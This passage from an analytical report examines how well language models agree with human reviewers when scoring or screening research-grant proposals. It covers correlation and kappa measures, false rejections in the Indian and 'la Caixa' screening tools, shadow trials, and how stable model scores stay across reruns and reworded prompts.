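*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations. The team used two-page proposals from the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers compete for time on instruments that probe materials with neutrons. The proposals covered three instruments over 20 rounds. For every pair of proposals in a round, the team asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise both, compare them and name a winner or a tie, rather than give scores.

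They turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each proposal a positive number for its strength. If proposals *i* and *j* have strengths *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, the model sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. A computer starts with equal strengths and adjusts them until they make the observed wins and losses as likely as possible. Then each proposal's expected number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair meets equally often, as here, the strengths rank the proposals in the same order as counting wins, with ties as half-wins. The method is more useful when a funder compares only a sample of the pairs, because it gives more credit for beating a strong proposal than a weak one.

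The AI and human rankings correlated at around 0.6 in most rounds, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. A typical round for one of the instruments had only 30 to 50 proposals. With 40 proposals, a true correlation of 0.6 could by chance be measured as anything from about 0.35 to 0.77. Two choices in the analysis also make the results look better than they are.

The first concerns ties. When two proposals had the same human score, Ding and colleagues ordered them by the AI's result, and when two had the same AI result, they ordered them by the human score. This inflates the correlation between the two rankings by an amount that depends on how many ties there were. If reviewers had given every proposal the same score, the human ranking would have been identical to the AI's, and the correlation would have been 1. Giving tied proposals the same average rank, the standard method, would have avoided this.

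Ding and colleagues also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 once they remove the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings disagree most. Removing the largest disagreements raises any correlation, and even two random rankings would reach about 0.2 this way. A committee could still use the list of disagreements to decide which proposals to look at again, as the team suggests. But these are the cases in which using the tool would change a decision, so a funder needs the correlation with them included.

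The team then checked both rankings against publications. For each round, they computed a score that is higher when the top-ranked proposals produced more papers. The AI's ranking scored 0.48 and the human ranking 0.47 on one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 on another. Ding and colleagues conclude that the AI was no worse than the reviewers at finding productive proposals. That is correct, but a ranking unrelated to publications would average about 0.5, so neither did clearly better than chance. The test also covers only accepted proposals, so it can't show whether either ranking would have separated them from the rejected ones.

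Even with these corrections, a correlation of around 0.6 would probably not fall to the UK level. The proposals were short and technical, and all asked for time on a particular instrument. Comparing them in pairs may also suit a language model better than scoring them one at a time. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because Gemini didn't also score the proposals individually.

### Which measure informs which decision

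Thelwall and colleagues report only rank-based measures because they consider AI scores to be on the wrong scale. Other researchers prefer to measure how close AI scores are to expert scores. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found this when comparing four models' scores with the average scores of a human panel on 70 one-page proposals by student teams in computer science.

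GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, came within 0.48 points of the panel's average on a five-point scale, closer than the typical human reviewer at 0.57. But its ordering of the proposals was less similar to the panel's, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.58 for reviewers. Qwen 2.5 72B was about as close as a human, at 0.58 points, but when it ranked proposals on the same question, its correlation with the panel was only 0.07. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked proposals 0.83 points too low on average, but its scores had the highest correlation of the four models, at 0.46.

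A tool can get close to human scores just by scoring every proposal near the middle of the scale. In the UK competitions, a program that gave every proposal the same score, the reviewers' average, would be off by only about 0.65 points but could not rank the proposals.

The human figures in this comparison are too high, though, because Chen and colleagues compared each reviewer with a panel average that included the reviewer's own score. If three reviewers' scores were unrelated, each reviewer's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the panel average, because they make up a third of it. A fair comparison would leave out one reviewer at a time and compare both that reviewer and the AI with the remaining reviewers.

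Weighted kappa combines order and closeness in one number. It measures agreement beyond chance, and in its usual quadratic form a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations and *d* is the difference between their averages, then

kappa = 2*rs*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *d*²).

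In the first EPSRC competition, the standard deviations were 0.82 for reviewers and 0.29 for Gemma, and the averages differed by 0.33. If we take *r* as 0.26, kappa is 0.14. Rescaling Gemma's scores to match the reviewers' average and spread raises kappa to 0.26 without changing the ranking. A low kappa can therefore mean that a tool's scores don't separate good proposals from bad, or that they have a different average or spread from the reviewers' scores, and only the second problem is easy to fix.

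| Measure | What it describes | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, or share of pairs in the same order | Whether the tool orders proposals as experts do | Using the tool to rank a whole competition or to set the order of discussion |
| Weighted kappa | Whether its scores could stand in for a reviewer's on the same scale | Adding an AI score to reviewers' scores without rescaling |
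| Difference in average score | Whether it is harsher or more generous | Applying a fixed pass mark, or using AI scores for only some proposals |
| Agreement near the cutoff | Whether the same proposals end up above the line | Choosing whom to fund or screen out |

The difference in averages matters a great deal if the funder uses the tool only where it couldn't find a third reviewer, but it is harmless if every proposal gets an AI score and only the order counts. In the second ESRC competition, Gemma's scores averaged 0.77 points higher than the reviewers', so using Gemma as the third reviewer would raise a proposal's average by about a quarter of a point. Gemma's scores also have a narrow spread, so they can hardly change the ranking if a funder simply averages them with the reviewers' scores. Gemma would then have perhaps a third of the influence of the reviewer it replaced.

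Comparing average scores can also hide disagreement about individual proposals, because two judges can have identical averages and still disagree about every proposal. *FundingClaw* (2026), for example, describes an AI system for writing grant proposals and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Its evidence for trusting this judge is that the model's average marks on six criteria are close to those given by experienced Chinese applicants and reviewers.

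Agreement near the funding cutoff is the measure closest to what applicants care about, and the one researchers report least. The correlations give a rough estimate of it if scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a funder has 500 proposals and money for 100. A random draw would pick about 20 of the reviewers' top 100. A tool with Gemma's correlation of 0.26 would pick about 31, and a fourth human reviewer, at 0.34, would pick about 35. Most researchers would call the neutron study's correlation of 0.6 strong. A tool at that level would pick about 50, so about half of the grants would still go to applicants the reviewers would not have chosen.

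Some studies count decisions, but these counts can also mislead. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identified accepted telescope proposals with an accuracy of 87%. Readers also need to know how many rejected proposals the system would have accepted, because a system that accepts every proposal would identify all the accepted ones.

A more informative design compares the tool with the people it might replace. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes such a test by a small US funder on more than 200 past applications. The funder's AI system, built on an unnamed model, ranked proposals by comparing them in pairs. It was as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that were eventually funded. The reviewers had an advantage, because their shortlists helped decide which proposals could be funded. But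 the AI system searched the literature, where it could have found traces of funded projects, so the funder would need to rule out leakage before relying on the result.

### Stronger models

Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the best models of late 2026, and there is some evidence that stronger models agree better with experts. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts and five models scored 72 research ideas in AI. The correlation between model and expert scores rose with the strength of the model, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57.

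The paper leaves unclear whether GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is the average of its correlations with single experts or its correlation with the average of all three. If it is the former, the model has matched the experts. If it is the latter, the model falls somewhat short, because a fourth expert would be expected to reach about 0.67.

In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-generated proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores. *IdeaScientist* treats these figures as comparable, but an average is less noisy than one expert's scores and so is easier to correlate with. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the first two would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. On this evidence, the AI judges are close to human level but probably still a little below it.

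*Ideation Arena* (2026), a larger test, found less favourable results. In it, 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on pairs of AI-generated proposals without knowing which system had written them. Fourteen AI judges agreed with the experts' overall preference in 60 to 73% of cases, most in the low to middle 60s. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Gemma's 57 to 61% on the UK proposals is similar, but the two sets of pairs are not equally hard, so comparing the figures is little help in judging which models are better.

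None of these tests used real grant applications. Agreement among their experts was 0.56 or 0.57, more than twice the UK reviewers' 0.24, so the models had a much more consistent standard to match. AI-written ideas in one field also differ from real applications, which come from chemists, historians and engineers and include track records and budgets. GPT-6 Astra would very likely beat Gemma on the UK proposals, but we don't know by how much, and UKRI's secure system would have to be able to run such a model to test this.

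A tool that matched reviewers on applications from before ChatGPT could also diverge from their scores as more applicants use AI to write. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had four human reviewers and two strong 2026 models score 32 one-page research plans. On the eight plans written by people, the human reviewers averaged 3.5 and the models 3.5 to 3.6. On the 24 written by AI, the human average was still 3.5, but both models averaged about 4.4 or 4.5.

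### Acceptance rules from essay scoring

Companies that run large examinations have used software to score essays for decades, and they have had to decide when it agrees with human markers well enough. The best-known rules come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three worked at ETS, the American company behind the GRE. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe how testing programmes apply the thresholds. Here they are with Gemma's results on the UK reviewers' scores, using rank correlations as a rough substitute for the measures ETS uses:

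| Rule | Threshold | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a human marker (weighted kappa or correlation) | At least 0.70 | 0.19: fails |
| Drop compared with agreement between two humans | Less than 0.10 | 0.06: passes |
| Difference in average score, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.93: fails |

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size, squared, means the software accounts for about half of the variation in scores. No UK grant reviewer would meet that threshold either. Casabianca and colleagues studied a short writing task in which test takers described a picture, and the scores of two human markers correlated at 0.82. ETS trains its markers in the scoring guide, certifies them before they start and monitors them afterwards. Grant reviewers get far less preparation for a far vaguer task, and *Silicon Reviewers*, by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj,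 puts typical agreement in peer review at a kappa of 0.17. Even a perfect tool would only just reach a correlation of 0.70 with the average score of three UK reviewers.

The second rule adapts better because it compares the tool with a human, but it becomes too lenient when humans disagree. If reviewers correlate with each other at 0.24, a tool that correlates with them at 0.15 would pass. A ratio would be stricter. For instance, a funder might require the tool to reach 90% of the correlation between single reviewers. Gemma, at 77%, would fail. The 90% threshold is a policy choice that should depend on whether the tool's score supplements reviewers' scores or replaces one. Failing the third rule matters least because subtracting a constant would fix it.

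The thresholds have critics in educational testing too. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average score, which comfortably meets two of the three rules. Yet the software predicted scores on that item poorly, with a proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) of 0.25, where a perfect tool gets 1. PRMSE measures how much better the software is than a blanket guess of the average at predicting the score a response would get if endlessly many people marked it.

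PRMSE suits grant review because it separates the tool's errors from the reviewers'. The calculation starts by dividing the correlation between the tool and a single reviewer by the square root of the correlation between two reviewers. For Gemma that is 0.186 / √0.242, or 0.38. Squaring it gives 0.14, the highest PRMSE Gemma could reach after ideal rescaling. A single human reviewer would get 0.24. Researchers haven't agreed on a threshold for PRMSE. It also requires a sample with at least two human scores per item, which funders already have for most proposals but examiners have to pay extra for.

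Williamson and colleagues never meant agreement to be sufficient. They also ask for:

- a fit between what the software can score and what the test is for
- links with independent measures of the same ability
- results that hold across different tasks and versions of the test
- evidence about the consequences for different groups of test takers

The third item on this list is especially hard for a funder. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* criticizes scoring software for needing new training and validation for each essay question, which makes every question a separate research project. An examiner can reuse a question with thousands of candidates, but a funding call may run only once, with a few hundred applicants and its own criteria. Gemma's correlation with individual panel members ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 across just four calls from two British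 councils.

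## Good proposals wrongly rejected by a screening tool

A funder loses the project when a triage tool screens out a good proposal, whereas a weak proposal that gets through takes reviewers a few hours to turn down. The funder therefore has to count these two mistakes separately.

### Recall and false rejections

Every proposal falls into one of four cells:

| | Tool passes it | Tool rejects it |
|---|---|---|
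| Full review would advance it | Correct pass | False rejection |
| Full review would not advance it | Weak proposal passed | Correct rejection |

Recall is the number of correct passes divided by the total in the top row. If full review would advance 100 proposals and the tool passes 90 of them, its recall is 90% and it has made 10 false rejections.

Recall means little unless we also know what share of proposals the tool rejects. A tool that rejects a tenth of proposals at random has a recall of about 90%. A funder should therefore check how far recall exceeds the share of proposals that the tool passes. Accuracy, the share of all proposals that the tool classifies correctly, is a worse guide, because a tool that rejects every proposal is 95% accurate when only 5% of applicants win.

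The number of false rejections depends on the cutoff as well as on the correlation. The next table gives rough estimates of how many of the reviewers' top 5% of proposals a tool would screen out, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Gemma 3 27B achieved a correlation of 0.26 on the UK proposals, and 0.6 is typical of the neutron-beam study.

| Tool's correlation with reviewers | Top proposals lost if it rejects the lowest 10% | Top proposals lost if it rejects the lowest 50% |
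|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 7% |

A weak tool that rejects a tenth of proposals loses fewer of the best ones than a much stronger tool that rejects half. These estimates use a bell curve in which the tool's errors are spread evenly across proposals, so they are too optimistic for a tool that is especially bad at recognising one kind of good proposal.

### Keywords against a language model in India

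*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells of the confusion matrix for 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. The call favoured policy research over technology development. A screening committee had sent 323 proposals to peer review and rejected 636, and the team tried to reproduce those decisions from each proposal's stated objectives. One method matched the text against hand-compiled keyword lists. The other asked an LLM for a yes or no answer on whether the objectives fitted the call's themes.

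| | Keyword method | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Committee advanced, tool passed | 255 | 148 |
| Committee advanced, tool rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Committee rejected, tool passed | 115 | 96 |
| Committee rejected, tool rejected | 521 | 540 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Share of all proposals passed | 39% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The LLM was 72% accurate, while a program that rejected all 959 proposals would have been 66% accurate. Compared with the keyword method, the LLM would have spared peer reviewers 19 more unwanted proposals but lost 107 more wanted ones. A funder would prefer the LLM only if it thought avoiding one unnecessary review was worth losing more than five proposals that its own committee wanted to see.

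The LLM's strictness explains part of the gap. It passed only 244 proposals, so its recall could not have exceeded 76% even if the committee had chosen all of them. A more lenient cutoff probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though. To match the keyword method with the same number of passes, the LLM would have needed 107 of the committee's choices among the next 126 proposals, but only about a quarter of the proposals it rejected were the committee's choices.

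How far the result applies to LLMs in general is much less clear. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, because they weren't trying to benchmark particular ones, so it could have been small or old. To keep the filter strict, they also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. A rule meant to exclude drone engineering, for example, might also reject a proposal on how to regulate drones. The paper doesn't separate the false rejections caused by these rules from those caused by the model.

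The keyword method may also perform worse than its results suggest. People wrote the lists for this call, and the paper describes no set of proposals held back for testing. If the team adjusted the lists after seeing which of the 959 proposals the lists misclassified, recall would probably fall on the next year's applications. A funder could test this by running the unchanged lists on the following round. Applicants who learned which words were on the lists could also add them to their proposals.

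The study assessed proposals for fit with the call, not scientific merit. At one point Nagarajappa and colleagues describe the committee's 323 choices as fundable, but these proposals had only qualified for peer review. Keywords are a sensible way to check a proposal's subject, but a very poor way to detect that its sample is too small. The study therefore supports using keyword lists to check scope, but can't show whether either method would find scientifically weak proposals. No second committee screened the same proposals, so there is no human recall to compare with the 79% and the 46%.

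The funder could have lost fewer good proposals by screening out only the 495 that both methods rejected. It would then have lost at most the 68 good proposals that the keyword method wrongly rejected, and probably fewer, because the LLM had passed some of the proposals that the keyword method rejected. However, 464 proposals would have gone to peer review instead of 370.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening tool

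The "la Caixa" Foundation, one of southern Europe's largest charities, requires three models to agree before it flags a proposal. It uses the models in its main biomedical programme, which offers researchers in Spain and Portugal grants of up to €1 million. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who all work for the foundation or its contractors, describe how the system works in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

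Two of the models are versions of BioLinkBERT and the third is BioELECTRA. All three are language models with around 100 million parameters each, far fewer than Gemma 3 27B, and they don't follow written instructions. The foundation trained them on the full texts of past proposals, without personal or institutional details, and on the scores from 1 to 8 that peer reviewers had given. For the 2023 round, it sorted the past proposals into a bottom class (below 5.54), a middle class and a top class (above 6.19), and the models learned to predict a proposal's class from its text. The foundation flags a new proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

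Peer-review scores seem to be better for finding weak proposals than for choosing winners. In 2020 the average finalist moved 3.79 places out of 12 between the peer reviewers' ranking and the interview panel's, close to the 3.97 places expected from a random shuffle.

The models flag proposals that resemble ones reviewers marked down in the past, without applying any criteria. The foundation warns its staff and experts that the models can flag a good proposal merely because it is unusual. Two people who have served on its selection committees therefore read every flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review. The foundation also reruns the models on each section alone, and on the full text with one section removed, to see which parts led to the flag.

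Before using the system, the foundation ran it alongside the 2022 round without letting it affect the result. All three models flagged 116 of the 546 proposals, while at least one model flagged 216. The human checkers would have reinstated 30 of the 116, leaving 86 rejections. Every proposal still went through the normal process, and one of the 86 won a grant. The peer reviewers had disagreed about it because some thought its impact would be too local. The checkers also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and would have rejected one that went on to win a grant. Both winners looked very different from the projects the programme usually funds.

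The system went live in 2023. Most of the figures below come from the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* pages for 2023 to 2026. The numbers of proposals flagged and reinstated in 2025 come from a report in *Nature*, quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Submitted | Flagged | Reinstated | Screened out | Peer reviewed | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
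| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 430 | 33 |
| 2024 | 580 | – | – | 41 | 535 | 29 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 638 | 34 |
| 2026 | 800 | – | – | 78 | 721 | 32 |

(Another four proposals failed a formal check in 2024, and one applicant withdrew in 2026 after the models flagged the proposal.) The checkers reinstated more than a third of flagged proposals in both years with full figures, so they weren't approving every flag. This doesn't show that they reinstated the right ones.

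Each proposal gets at least three peer reviews, so the 76 rejections in 2025 saved at least 228 reviews, a modest tenth or so of the total, but required 244 quick checks. Many of the checkers in the 2022 trial doubted that this was worth the effort, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that looking for a reasonable doubt takes much less effort than a full review. They also estimate that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review are still immature, so a lottery at that stage might fund some of them.

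A false rejection now has worse consequences for the applicant. Under "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025, applicants whom the foundation screened out could not appeal, but they could apply again the next year. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars anyone who led a proposal screened out in 2026 from leading one in 2027. If both checkers miss a mistake, the applicant now loses two rounds. Applicants whose proposals scored below 5.50 in peer review face the same ban, but at least three experts have reviewed their proposals in full.

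### Why the mistakes stay hidden

Inés Bouzón Arnaiz of the "la Caixa" Foundation told *Nature*, as quoted in Briefly, that the system removes "proposals that have no chance of being finally selected". The 2022 trial found one exception. Nobody fully reviewed the proposals rejected in the live rounds, so any further exceptions there would have gone undetected.

If the flags and the human checks carried no information, the 76 proposals rejected in 2025 would have been as good as the rest. The foundation funded 5.3% of the proposals that reached peer review, so about four of the 76 would have won grants. The same calculation for the 258 proposals screened out over the four live rounds gives about 15 lost grants. Perfect screening would have lost none, but the table above could be the same in either case.

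In 2022 and 2023 the checkers reinstated 65 flagged proposals. If these had been typical, about 11 would have reached interview, but only one did, and it didn't win. The checkers presumably reinstated the more promising of the flagged proposals, so those they rejected would probably have done even worse. This is good, though indirect, evidence that the flag picks out weaker proposals, provided the peer reviewers didn't know which ones the models had flagged. It is less reassuring about unusual proposals, which the models and the checkers may both undervalue.

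Hidden mistakes can also affect later rounds. The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues intend to count the screened-out proposals, which have no peer-review scores, as examples of weak ones. A good proposal that the system wrongly rejected would train the models to flag others like it. The team relies on the experts who oversee the system to keep the training data sound, but two experts have already agreed to every rejection, including the mistaken ones.

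### Shadow trials

In 2022 the foundation ran a shadow trial, in which the tool scores current proposals but its scores don't affect decisions. Every flagged proposal still gets a full review, so the funder can fill in all four cells of the table. UKRI's retrospective trial could do this too, using past applications. A shadow trial has the advantage of using new proposals, whose results can't have leaked into the model's training data and which applicants wrote with today's AI tools.

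False rejections can be counted reliably only if decision makers don't see the tool's output until they have finished. Stanford Impact Labs ran its AI system alongside its 2025–26 round, but deliberately showed the AI reports to key decision makers before they had settled the shortlist, to find out whether the reports added anything useful. The reports did inform decisions on marginal proposals. But this means the AI may have contributed to any agreement between its ranking and the final awards, so this design can't give a reliable count of false rejections.

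The main weakness of a shadow trial is that few proposals win grants, so there are few winners for the tool to wrongly reject. At a funding rate of about 5%, roughly 27 of the 546 proposals in the foundation's trial would have won, and losing one of them means a recall of 96%. The system and its checkers would have passed 84% of all proposals. Random screening at the same rate would have had a recall of about 84% and lost about four winners on average, but about one random trial in 18 would have lost no more than one. The trial alone is therefore only moderate evidence that the system beats chance, but the poor results of the reinstated proposals strengthen that evidence considerably.

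The results of a shadow trial also go out of date. The foundation has retrained its models since 2022, and applicants' writing has changed. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, list public access to the screening algorithm among the foundation's plans. Applicants could then test a draft and fix whatever caused a flag. This would help people with good but oddly written proposals, but also people trying to disguise weak ones, although peer reviewers would catch most of the weak proposals later.

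Some programmes don't have the data to trial a screening tool. The foundation considered the same approach for its innovation grants, but it had too few past proposals to train a model, and their format and criteria had varied too much.

### Blind review of flagged proposals

Once a tool is live, a funder can keep measuring its mistakes by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to full review. The sample has to be random because staff would favour proposals that someone already had doubts about rejecting. Reviewers and panel members must not know which proposals the tool flagged. The sampled proposals should also compete for real grants, since a panel may be more generous when no money is at stake.

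The funder can sample from all flagged proposals before the human check, which measures the tool's mistakes, or only from those that the checkers have agreed to reject, which measures the mistakes of the whole procedure. The procedure's mistakes matter more to applicants.

Suppose the foundation had sent half of its 76 rejections in 2025 to blind review and funded one. That would suggest that about two of the 76 would have won grants. Recall would be 34 / (34 + 2), or 94%, compared with 89% for random screening. Some proposals in such a sample would win only because they happened to get favorable reviewers, but the same is true of some proposals funded in the ordinary way, so the comparison is fair.

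A fairly small sample can show that a flag carries some information. If flagged proposals won as often as others, at 5.3%, the chance that none of 55 flagged proposals would win is about 5%. Interviews give an answer sooner, because 14% of peer-reviewed proposals reached that stage in 2025. If none of 20 flagged proposals got an interview, the funder could be fairly sure that the flag was informative. Comparing the peer reviewers' scores for flagged and unflagged proposals would use even more of the evidence.

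Showing that false rejections are rare takes far more. If a share *p* of flagged proposals would win grants, the chance that none of *n* sampled proposals wins is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, a funder needs a sample large enough that 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299.

In other words, the funder has to review about 300 flagged proposals in full and fund none of them. If even one wins, it needs about 473. A handy approximation is that when none of *n* proposals wins, the upper limit on the funding rate is about 3 / *n*. Here are the exact limits for some other sample sizes:

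| Flagged proposals reviewed, none funded | Highest funding rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 76 | 3.9% |
| 258 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

At 76 rejections a year, the foundation would have to review every rejected proposal for about four years to reach the 1% limit, and the tool would save no peer reviews during that time. The foundation would also have retrained the models several times, so the early results might not apply to the latest version. A small funder may do better to decide how many lost grants it can accept. If the foundation reviewed 76 flagged proposals and funded none, it could expect to lose no more than about three grants for every 76 similar rejections. Whether that is acceptable when it awards 34 grants depends on its priorities.

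Large funders have an easier task. If a tool flagged a tenth of the roughly 19,000 applications that UKRI assesses in a year, UKRI could send 300 to blind review and still spare its reviewers the other 1,600. Even a 1% limit on wrongful rejections would still allow for 16 lost grants among those 1,600, and the tool could do much worse in one competition than it does on average. UKRI would need to spread the sample across its competitions, so each would contribute too few proposals for a firm conclusion about that competition.

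## Stability under repetition, rephrasing and model updates

A shadow trial measures the errors of one tool on one occasion. If the tool would have flagged different proposals the next day, the trial is a poor guide to how it will treat future applicants. A funder therefore has to check that scores stay the same when nothing relevant to merit has changed. Five changes are worth testing:

| What changes | What a failure means for an applicant |
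|---|---|
| Nothing: the tool scores the same proposal again | The result was partly luck, and another run might have reversed it |
| The wording of the funder's prompt | The result depended on which of several equivalent instructions the staff happened to write |
| The wording of the proposal, but not its content | The same project would have done better in a different writing style |
| The order of the proposals being compared | The proposal lost a close comparison because of where it appeared in the prompt |
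| The version of the model | The same proposal would have passed in last year's round |

A tool can pass one stability test and fail another. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 models rate 250 summaries for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. One of them, the small Llama 3 8B, repeated every rating when it got the same prompt twice, but changed a third of its ratings when the prompt was reworded.

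### Running the same proposal again

The best evidence on repeated scoring of real grant proposals comes from Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They used six proposals to the EPSRC from one university's computer science department. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scored them from 1 to 6 in three set-ups:

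- Single pass: the model read the reviewing guidelines, the funding call and the whole proposal at once.
- Section by section: it separately reviewed the vision and approach, the team, the costs and the ethics, with related sections as background.
- Council: it wrote five reviews in different roles, such as cost analyst and methodological sceptic, ranked them, and then combined them as the council's chair.

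The team measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals, as opposed to differences between runs. If *P* is the variance between proposals, *R* the variance between runs (because one run may be more generous to everybody) and *E* the remaining random variance, then

ICC = *P* / (*P* + *R* + *E*).

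For the single pass, *P* was 0.13 and *R* and *E* totaled 0.80, so the ICC was 0.13 / 0.93, or 0.14. The council's ICC was slightly lower, at 0.11, despite using far more computing time. Reviewing section by section gave an ICC of 0.50.

A variance of 0.80 means that scores for the same proposal typically varied by about 0.9 points from run to run. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a repeatability coefficient to assess an AI exam marker. If we calculate the same coefficient here, two runs should differ by no more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.9, or about 2.5 points, 95% of the time. On a six-point scale, that could be the difference between "weak" and "excellent".

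Most of the documents in this experiment were altered copies of the same six proposals, so *P* may have been unusually small. The ICC could be higher in a full competition, but the 2.5-point difference between runs would still be a problem.

Scores can also be unreliable when they barely change, as at Norway's Foundation Dam. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, scored the abstracts of 11,513 conference papers three times. A paper's scores typically varied by only 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, yet the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.42 because most papers had nearly the same score. Single human reviewers of papers at that conference had an ICC of 0.33, so the model's repeated scores were only a little more consistent than scores from different reviewers.

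Another AI grader, which scored students' spoken explanations of their own code, was far more consistent, reaching 0.978 over five runs (*Explain Your Code*, 2026). Newer reviewing models also vary. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper varied by about 0.5 points out of ten for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

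A funder can make reruns agree by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement beyond chance across five identical runs was 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 at a more ordinary setting. But a low temperature mostly hides the model's uncertainty. The applicant gets the same score every time, even if a slightly different prompt would have produced a different one.

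### Rewording the funder's prompt

Subasic and colleagues tested the effect of rephrasing by writing five versions of each prompt that people judged equivalent. Five models then used them to assess chatbot conversations, answers to questions and summaries. Agreement was 0.89 when the prompt was unchanged. With reworded prompts, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's headline figure, or 0.40 according to its table of results by model. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions still agreed at 0.80.

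Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Each model judged every item twice with the same prompt and once with a reworded prompt. The team then measured how much lower agreement was between the two wordings than between the two identical runs. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points on the 1-to-5 coherence ratings, but by only 3 to 6 points on tasks where the model chose between two answers, such as which of two passages was more relevant. Ratings remained the least stable even after the team reduced the five-point scale to two categories. This is the more worrying result for most funders, who would want the tool to produce ratings.

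In the UK grant data, Gemma 3 27B gave proposals in the first ESRC competition an average score of 4.82 with the longer instructions that Thelwall and colleagues wrote, and 4.41 with the shorter ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 78% of proposals would have passed a mark of 4.6 with the long instructions and 34% with the short ones. The short instructions also left out detail about the criteria, so the two versions differed in more than wording. The funder could avoid this change in the pass rate by passing a fixed share of proposals instead of setting a fixed mark, although individual proposals might still change places in the ranking.

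### Averaging over runs and prompts

The usual remedy is to score each proposal several times and average the scores. The Spearman-Brown formula for averaging reviewers also applies to runs. Averaging ten single-pass runs leaves the variance between proposals at 0.13 but reduces the random variance from 0.80 to 0.08, so reliability rises from 0.14 to 0.13 / 0.21, or about 0.62.

The next table shows what percentage of decisions would change on a second attempt at each of these reliabilities, assuming that the tool rejects the lower half of proposals and that scores follow a bell curve. Deciding by coin toss would change 50%.

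| Set-up | Reliability of one run | Decisions that change on a rerun | Reliability of a ten-run average | Decisions that change with ten new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.14 | 46% | 0.62 | 29% |
| Council | 0.11 | 46% | 0.55 | 31% |
| Section by section | 0.50 | 33% | 0.91 | 14% |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one run, but computing is cheap compared with an expert's time. A more serious limitation is that averaging removes only errors that differ between runs. A constant preference for confident writing, for example, would remain part of the 0.13.

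Huang and Zhou found that averaging five runs raised GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.48. But averaging did not improve accept-or-reject decisions at a fixed pass mark. Agreement with reviewers stayed at a kappa of about 0.05 because the model gave nearly every paper a passing score each time. One paper that all three human reviewers had scored 1 out of 10 got a 7 from the model under three different scoring methods.

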